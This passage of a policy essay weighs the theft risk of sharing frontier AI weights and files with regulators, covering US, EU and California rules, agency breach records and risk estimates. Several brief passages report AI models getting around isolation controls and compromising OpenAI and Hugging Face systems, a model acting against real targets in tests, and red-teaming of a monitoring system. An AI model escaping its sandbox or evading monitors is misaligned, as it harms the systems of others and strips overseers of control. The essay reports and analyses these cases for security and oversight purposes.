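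Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Analysts quoted by Hsiao were more doubtful that the program would get flaws fixed than that it would find them. Their doubt also matters for secrecy, because if AI models find flaws faster than programmers can fix them, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows and becomes more valuable to steal.

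The clearinghouse could do much of its work without keeping full instructions for every attack. It can avoid duplicate scans by knowing which software someone is examining, and set priorities by knowing how serious a flaw is and how many people use the product. Confirming that a flaw is real requires the technical details, but one small team could do that on a separate system and delete the details once a patch is out. The finder and the software's maintainer would still have them.

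The details could also get out without a hack. Ropes & Gray pointed out that someone might later subpoena data a company had shared with the clearinghouse. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect companies from some lawsuits, but the firm advised them to check that it covers what they share.

### The framework nobody can read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by early August 2026 and decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, listed the gaps (Conner, 2026). Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended an August 4 meeting at the White House.

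Officials told reporters that a covered frontier model must be closed, meaning the public can't download its weights. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either requirement. Officials said they were considering adding open-weight models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Leaving them out does little harm to confidentiality, because a developer that is about to publish its weights has less to lose from a leak.

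Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026) has the most detail on security. During the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios didn't specify whose employees, and only people who have seen the framework can tell. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would make it a rule against companies using a powerful model internally before the review is over. If it means government employees, the limit would protect against theft.

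It is also unclear who would run the high-security environment. Using the developer's own data center would keep the weights in one place, while a government facility would hold a second copy that attackers could steal instead.

Access logs help only if someone monitors them, and nobody did at the OCC. Ideally, both the agency and the developer would monitor them. Officials from several agencies will carry out the reviews, so there may be no single office responsible for noticing that something is wrong.

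Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions, and this should limit the exposure. A theft would let a rival use the model weeks before its release, although stolen weights would still do more damage than a public release through the developer's own service.

### The argument over secrecy

Some secrecy is easy to defend. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* explains that detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. Developers that knew the questions could also train their models to pass.

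Critics objected that the White House had kept secret much more than the tests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained about "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world", quoted in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned".

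Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask which agencies would decide that a model was a security risk, whether outside experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They proposed an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which would have made the procedure public while keeping the tests secret.

Smaller companies had a separate grievance, because most of them were not at the meeting. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy helps large developers. The invited companies had commented on a draft, but officials wouldn't let them scan or photograph the final document. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) reported that they were essentially relying on memory. Sources told Axios that they still didn't know who would review the models.

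The critics have the better argument on the protections for company secrets. A developer can't compare its own security with the government's from memory. The government could publish how long agencies keep a model, when they delete it and how soon they warn a developer about a breach without helping an attacker. It could reasonably keep the location and design of the secure environment secret.

Developers may also have less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Large banks emailed less to the OCC after its breach, and an AI company can in principle decline to share anything. But on June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The Center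 for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these episodes as proof that companies have to cooperate. The think tank, a consistent opponent of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a developer that saw a competitor lose its product for weeks would hesitate to tell the government that its storage wasn't good enough.

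### Europe asks, and must protect what it gets

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers must keep technical documentation that covers a model's architecture, training methods, data and test results. They have to give the Commission's AI Office the full file only on request, and until then someone who hacks the Commission can't steal it. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may ask for access through an API, which lets it send questions to a model on the developer's servers, or through other technical means, including the source code. An API is safer because the model stays on those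 servers.

Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a theft of weights. Companies that sign the code also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of these models. The office therefore accumulates sensitive files, including descriptions of how developers protect their weights.

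Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission and national authorities to request only information that is strictly necessary. They must protect trade secrets and source code, have adequate cybersecurity, and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. The deletion rule is the best of these protections because hackers can't steal deleted data. Article 78 doesn't set a deadline for the Commission to tell a developer that it has lost the developer's file.

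The Commission disclosed three breaches of its own systems in 2026:

- On January 30 it detected an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. The attackers may have obtained some names and contact details. The Commission said it had contained the attack within nine hours and found no compromised devices, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026).
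- On March 24 it found intruders in an Amazon cloud account behind its public websites, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). The stolen data may have belonged to 42 of the Commission's internal clients and at least 29 other EU bodies, according to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected.
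- In October it detected an attack in which the hackers used AI. Names and email addresses of people registered with EU Academy, its online training site, were exposed, according to Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*.

The October attack was the most disruptive. Lyon (2026), in *LIVE*, cites a Politico report that it affected the Commission's personnel and medical-claims systems for ten days. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) describes it as still going on in late November. China's involvement is a reported suspicion.

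None of the three attacks is known to have reached a developer's file. The Commission deserves some credit for announcing the January attack within a week and the March one within three days. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which has not said whether it keeps developers' files on separate systems.

### What California receives

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They have to publish their safety frameworks, so most of the information the law produces is public. But two kinds of report go privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

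Developers send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months unless they agree another schedule with the office. The summary could reveal that a developer has a powerful unannounced model, and what that model can do. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

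California's law counts a theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy who copied a model without causing such harm would not trigger a report to the state, while the European code would call for one within five days.

SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The office must protect the summaries about internal use from intruders and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. But it may send reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and the developer's security. An emergency agency has good reasons to share warnings, but each recipient then has a copy to protect.

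California has limited what hackers could steal from it by asking developers for summaries. It receives no weights, source code or login. However, officials can't check a summary against the model, so they depend on the developer's honesty and on employees who report problems.

### Looking without copying

Evaluators can check a developer's claims in more depth by working inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

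This arrangement resembles what banks wanted after the OCC breach, when they asked to keep their most sensitive files on their own systems. The developer's documents and weights stay where they are, and its security team can watch for unusual behaviour. An intruder at METR would still find any notes and drafts the evaluators keep there, which can be very revealing, as the OCC's emails were. The arrangement therefore protects secrets much better if evaluators also write and keep their notes and drafts on the developer's machines.

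On-site work has drawbacks for both Anthropic and METR. It gives six more people wide access at Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit or deceive any of them. METR can work there only as long as Anthropic allows it, and it has no legal power to demand documents. A government inspector could have that power, but would need a way to record evidence that the developer couldn't alter.

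Secure remote access is a middle option. The evaluator sends questions over an encrypted connection to a model on the developer's servers and gets back only the answers. The developer can issue a login that expires after a few days, works only from particular computers and allows a limited number of questions. It can also check the login's use against the test schedule. Limits like these would have made the stolen BeyondTrust key much less useful against the Treasury.

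| | Copy on a government machine | Remote access | Work inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an intruder at the agency could take | The weights | A login and saved answers | Notes, if evaluators take them back |
| Who could see the evaluators' questions | The agency | The agency and the developer | Usually both |
| Who could end the access | The agency | The developer | The developer |
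| Best suited to | Classified tests | Most tests of what a model can do | Checks of security, training and internal use |

The main drawback of remote access is that the developer can see the government's test questions. It can then train its next model to pass the test, and it can learn something about the government's worries from which weapons or software the questions cover. Contracts can forbid the developer to read or keep the questions, but an outsider would find it hard to check compliance.

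A secure facility inside the developer's own data center would let officials ask a model classified questions without moving its weights to an agency. Remote access to ordinary servers does not work for such questions, and neither does a desk in an ordinary office. The company would have to build the facility and find enough staff with clearances to run it, which is much easier for Google than for a start-up.

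## Does the record show that regulators would lose AI secrets?

How much information a developer should give an agency depends partly on how likely a state is to steal it from the agency. The main evidence is what has happened to agencies so far.

| Case | Way in | Time before discovery | Who noticed | What the intruders got | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2012–15 | Unknown for the first intruder; a contractor's login for the second | About 20 months; 343 days | An unnamed third party; then OPM's own staff | Files on 21.5 million people | Official: China |
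| SolarWinds, 2020 | Signed software update, among other routes | About five months at the Treasury | FireEye, another victim | Mainly email, across nine agencies | Official: Russia |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | Microsoft's stolen signing key | 2 days at State, 17 at Commerce | State Department | Officials' email | Official: China |
| OCC, 2023–25 | Service account; theft of its credentials unexplained | About 21 months | Microsoft | About 150,000 emails, by press accounts | Absent |
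| Treasury, 2024 | Key stolen from BeyondTrust | About three months | BeyondTrust | Access to over 3,000 files, by press accounts | Official: China |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Flaws with incomplete patches | Unclear at the agencies | Eye Security | Unclear | Microsoft named Chinese groups |
| Federal courts, 2025 | Known, unrepaired weaknesses | Not public | Not public | Access to sealed criminal cases | Reported: Russia, at least in part |
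| FBI surveillance data, 2026 | An internet provider's vendor | Not public | Not public | Data on surveillance targets | Reported: China |
| CIA, FBI and Agriculture, November 2026 | The AI tool Artex | Not public | Not public | Unclear | Reported: China |
| FinCEN, November 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Access to some systems | Absent |

Agencies made only two of the seven discoveries whose finder is public, while suppliers, security companies and one unnamed third party made the other five. In half of the ten cases, the hackers got in at least partly through a supplier or contractor. Detection hasn't clearly become faster. The State Department caught an intrusion quickly in June 2023, but one at the OCC that lasted 21 months had begun only a few weeks earlier.

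The intruders mostly got email and working documents. Only the OCC has confirmed that an intruder read confidential information from the companies it oversees, and nobody has officially blamed a state for that. Hackers also stole companies' submissions in two cases outside the table. They took unpublished earnings filings from the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2016 and documents about Covid-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency in 2020.

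### The case for expecting a theft

Since 2020, hackers have broken into the Treasury or one of its bureaus four times and into Commerce Department email twice. Official accounts blame foreign governments for four of those six break-ins. Both departments now have a role in reviewing frontier AI models.

That history may understate the danger to AI secrets. In a talk written up as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, argued that the top states can break into almost any target but have to choose carefully. An attack through an unknown flaw can cost millions of dollars to develop, and it may stop working once a victim notices it. If he is right, an agency's past losses partly reflect how much states wanted the files it held then, and holding a copy of a frontier model would make it a higher-priority target.

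States also keep trying, and they change their methods quickly. Constantin reported that Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, said China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use a better tool. A regulator that blocks one method can expect the same intruders to return with another. Even if it tightens its own logins, a mistake at Microsoft can still let hackers steal its email.

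The table leaves out thefts that nobody noticed. Ladish believes that most state attacks go undetected, because most names on the NSA's leaked target lists never appear in public reports of breaches. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the NSA may not have breached everyone on its lists, and victims that do find an intruder often keep quiet. But the OCC case shows how easily the public could have missed a big theft. One team at Microsoft ended that intrusion, and if the team had missed it, the intruder might still be reading the OCC's email.

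Governments can also lose secrets they are determined to protect. Ladish's first example is the F-35 fighter, which the United States spent more than $50 billion designing. China stole many of the plans by starting with the less secure companies among the fighter's many contractors. CAISI creates a similar weak point when it shares draft reports with other agencies.

The Congressional Research Service warned that model details in federal systems could attract attackers. After the OCC breach, the banks' trade groups made a stronger version of this argument about their own regulators. Neither concluded that regulators should receive no information.

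### What the table can't show

Agencies disclose many break-ins because the law requires it, but they rarely announce the attacks they stop. The failed phishing of the Commerce Department in 2018 became public only because prosecutors described it in an indictment. A list of breaches omits stopped attacks and agencies that no state tried to enter. This makes agencies look less secure than they are, while the undetected thefts make them look more secure, and no public data show which effect is larger. The table is good evidence that states can steal from civilian agencies, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of a theft in a given year.

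Comparisons with companies have the same problem. Inspectors general, congressional committees and auditors publish what they find at agencies, so outsiders know about OPM's missing server list and the OCC's service account. A private company can often deal with an intrusion without publishing anything. These disclosure rules must explain part of the difference between the agencies' long public record and the AI developers' short one.

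The SolarWinds hack comes closest to showing what share of exposed organizations are compromised. The intruders went on to compromise well under 1 percent of the nearly 18,000 organizations that received the malicious update. But they chose their victims, and they would probably have chosen an agency that held frontier models.

A break-in at a department can also expose only some of its files. The Treasury intruders reached a tiny part of what the department holds, mainly files that staff had saved on their own computers. Whether they could have reached an AI developer's file would therefore have depended largely on whether an official had saved a copy on one of those computers.

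Information that agencies kept apart from everyday email and office computers seems to have been safer. The Treasury intruders did not get into classified systems, FinCEN reported no evidence of a breach of its two main databases, and no theft of the court documents on stand-alone computers has come to light. One apparent exception is the breach of CIA and FBI systems, which the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies* (2026) calls "classified". The Reuters text below it calls them only "sensitive", and earlier reports described the CIA's as unclassified.

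This evidence for separation is encouraging but not strong. FinCEN gave its assurance very early, and a very capable intruder on a classified network might have gone undetected. Agencies also store less on these systems and let fewer people use them, which would make them safer even without separation.

Many of the failures, such as the password-only logins at OPM and the missing alerts at the OCC, were basic and have well-understood fixes. Agencies can also act fast on a clear instruction, as they did when CISA told them to disconnect Orion.

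But the White House had to tell agencies three times in ten years to strengthen their logins, so the fact that a remedy exists is weak evidence that a whole department will apply it. It is better evidence that the staff of a small new store of AI files would apply it, since a few people could run the store under strict rules from the first day, without decades of old software.

### Who draws which conclusion

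Some of the people most worried about foreign spies want the government to be more involved with AI developers. Arnold (2025), a political scientist, compared the leading labs to private nuclear facilities in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He would leave low-risk models mostly alone and require safety evaluations for medium-risk models. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. He proposes this despite having written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy.

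His plan wouldn't require agencies to keep copies of the weights, because auditors could inspect the developer's own data center. But it would create a different target for hackers, because every engineer who applied for a clearance would have to disclose the kind of personal information that China stole from OPM. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to recruit or blackmail people with access to the weights.

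Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic. She wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with developers (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Collecting developers' secrets adds to their risk, but an agency that also warns them about planned attacks may reduce it.

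The leading developers also support outside scrutiny. OpenAI called for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, The Jerusalem Post reported. Both companies have an interest in shaping the rules that will bind them. But they would also be the first victims of a leak, so their support suggests that they consider the risk manageable, at least under terms they would accept.

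Supporters of light regulation mostly argue from incentives. In Arnold's summary, companies already want to avoid disasters and stay ahead of China, so heavy rules are unnecessary. The breach record gives their position a little support, because it is a practical reason to limit what agencies collect. But the argument from incentives depends on developers being able to protect their models from states, and there is good evidence that developers can't yet do this.

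### How well developers guard the same secrets

The usual standard comes from the research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for its study of how to protect model weights. They included 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The study focused on weights because a thief who has them can avoid most of the cost of building a model. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, while running it was estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

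Weights are also easier to guard than some other secrets, such as a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. Weights can take up terabytes, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy on its way out. Even so, RAND noted that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

RAND defined five security levels, which Ladish described roughly like this:

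| Level | Whom it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attacks |
| 2 | Opportunistic criminals, such as most ransomware gangs |
| 3 | Fairly well-resourced groups without a state behind them |
| 4 | Most moderately resourced state operations, including those by less capable states |
| 5 | The most capable states, when they make the target a priority |

The levels depend on expert judgement, and RAND reported that its experts sometimes disagreed significantly. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. He thought they needed level 5, which RAND said might take up to five years of research and development. He guessed that level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it when its competitors didn't would fall behind them.

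Arnold cited more specific warnings from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which was written with unusual access to the industry. The report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data center, and a way to work out a small model's design from the power its hardware used. These findings are worrying, but the cheap attacks are sabotage rather than theft, and reconstructing a small model's design falls far short of copying a frontier model's weights.

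Developers have since put more into security. OpenAI made a veteran FBI agent its head of corporate security in August 2025 and has hired from the CIA, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (2026). Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. It told investors that people using false identities keep applying to work there, and that states could pressure employees after they join. Regulators face the same risks with their own staff, and better network security does little to reduce them.

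In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. According to Mehta, Rosen told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". If that is right, they have moved less than one level since Ladish's guess, while their models have become far more valuable to steal.

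Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point. Its August 2026 risk report said that its protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that chain together several unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer met the higher standard of stopping them.

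A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten of Anthropic's controls over its model weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on how much data can leave. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them, so outsiders can't tell which controls have gaps. The company also expects protecting the weights to get harder, because it is adding computing power at suppliers with uneven security and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it blocks other ways to copy a model's abilities.

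In several of the intrusions in the table, the attackers didn't need to chain together unknown flaws. Hardware security keys, which Anthropic uses, would probably have kept out OPM's second intruder, who got in with a stolen password. A developer at level 3 could therefore be much better protected than the agencies were and still be unable to keep out a state willing to spend heavily.

Developers have also made some of the same mistakes as agencies. In April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its strongest. This route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As at the Treasury, a supplier was involved and the warning came from outside. But Anthropic cut off access within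 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at another AI company, Hugging Face (OpenAI). In September 2026, a participant in a bug-hunting program used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Neither case is known to have involved the theft of model weights, but both suggest that developers' defences have to improve as their products do.

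A leading developer probably guards weights better than a typical civilian agency would. It has more money and more specialists, and losing the weights could destroy much of the company's value. This is a judgement, because nobody has publicly rated agencies on RAND's scale and the federal audits mostly measure processes.

### What a second copy adds

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 20 percent chance each year of losing a model's weights to a state, and an agency with its own copy has a 10 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both keep the weights secret is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is 28 percent.

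If the developer improves its security until its own risk is 2 percent, the joint risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.9), or 11.8 percent. The agency's copy adds a similar amount of risk in both cases, 8 percentage points for the weak developer and 9.8 for the strong one, but it makes the strong developer's total risk almost six times as high.

The risk also builds up over time. An agency with a 10 percent risk of theft every year has a 59 percent chance of going five years without one (0.9 to the fifth power), so its risk of at least one theft is 41 percent.

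| | Yearly risk, no agency copy | Yearly risk, with agency copy | Five-year risk, no agency copy | Five-year risk, with agency copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak developer | 20% | 28% | 67% | 81% |
| Strong developer | 2% | 11.8% | 10% | 47% |

Deleting the copy after a 30-day review would remove most of the agency's share of the theft risk. It wouldn't help if an intruder was already in the agency's systems when the file arrived, as would have been the case at the OCC for 21 months.

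The 10 percent could also be too high, even for an agency that hackers often enter. If an agency has a 10 percent yearly chance of a break-in, and an intruder has a one in four chance of reaching the weights, the yearly risk to the weights is 2.5 percent. The strong developer's joint risk would then be about 4.5 percent instead of 11.8. The main benefit of separate storage is that an intruder in the agency's other systems is less likely to reach the weights, so a count of break-ins at the Treasury or Commerce can't simply be used as the risk to a developer's file.

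The calculations also assume that the developer's and the agency's risks are independent, which is not true if they share suppliers. Suppose both use the same cloud company, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that an intruder there gets into both. If their overall risks stay at 20 and 10 percent, the chance of a theft from at least one of them falls from 28 to about 24 percent, because some of the thefts now happen together, with the thief gaining little from a second copy of the same weights.

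An agency may hold secrets from several developers, so a single breach could expose them all. If five developers each have an independent 2 percent annual risk of losing their secrets, the chance that all five lose them in the same year is about three in a billion. If one agency stores all five companies' secrets together and has a 10 percent annual risk of losing the whole store, that chance is at least 10 percent. A cloud company that serves all five developers creates a similar danger, even if the agency holds nothing.

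A breach at an agency can also make a breach at the developer more likely, so the two risks are not always independent. Hackers who steal an agency's description of a developer's security can use it to help steal the model weights, even if the agency never held the weights.

### What it costs to leave regulators without access

An agency that receives no company secrets can't leak them, but it also can't check what developers claim. For almost a year, until April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, according to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report.

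Anthropic reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But it had to correct a risk rating it had already published. A regulator that relied on the company's summaries would have repeated the mistake, because the company didn't know about the gap. An inspector who asked to see the filter logs might have noticed that they were empty.

Outsiders given inside access have already found problems. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" mainly because of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, in which the model acted against real targets. Both were useful without a permanent copy of the weights on a regulator's network.

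Public reports can't replace this kind of access. Anthropic omitted the specific weaknesses of its monitoring from the public version of its report to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. This is sensible, but someone then has to read the full version in confidence. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June policy framework that transparency alone is "not sufficient for advanced AI", which goes further than the transparency rules its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in 2025.

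Oversight could also make theft from the developer less likely. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" on security, as Mehta reported. Such a requirement is hard to enforce unless someone can inspect the developer's defences.

Under the invented figures, if an agency keeps a copy of the weights and has a 10 percent risk of losing it, its inspections would have to cut the weak developer's risk from 20 to about 11 percent to leave the joint risk unchanged. No improvement would be enough for the strong developer, whose risk is only 2 percent to begin with. If the agency instead inspects without taking a copy, and its notes add only a 1 percent risk of theft, the weak developer's risk would have to fall only to about 19 percent. The strong developer's would still have to fall by half, to about 1 percent, so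 even an agency that takes no weights has to be careful with its notes.
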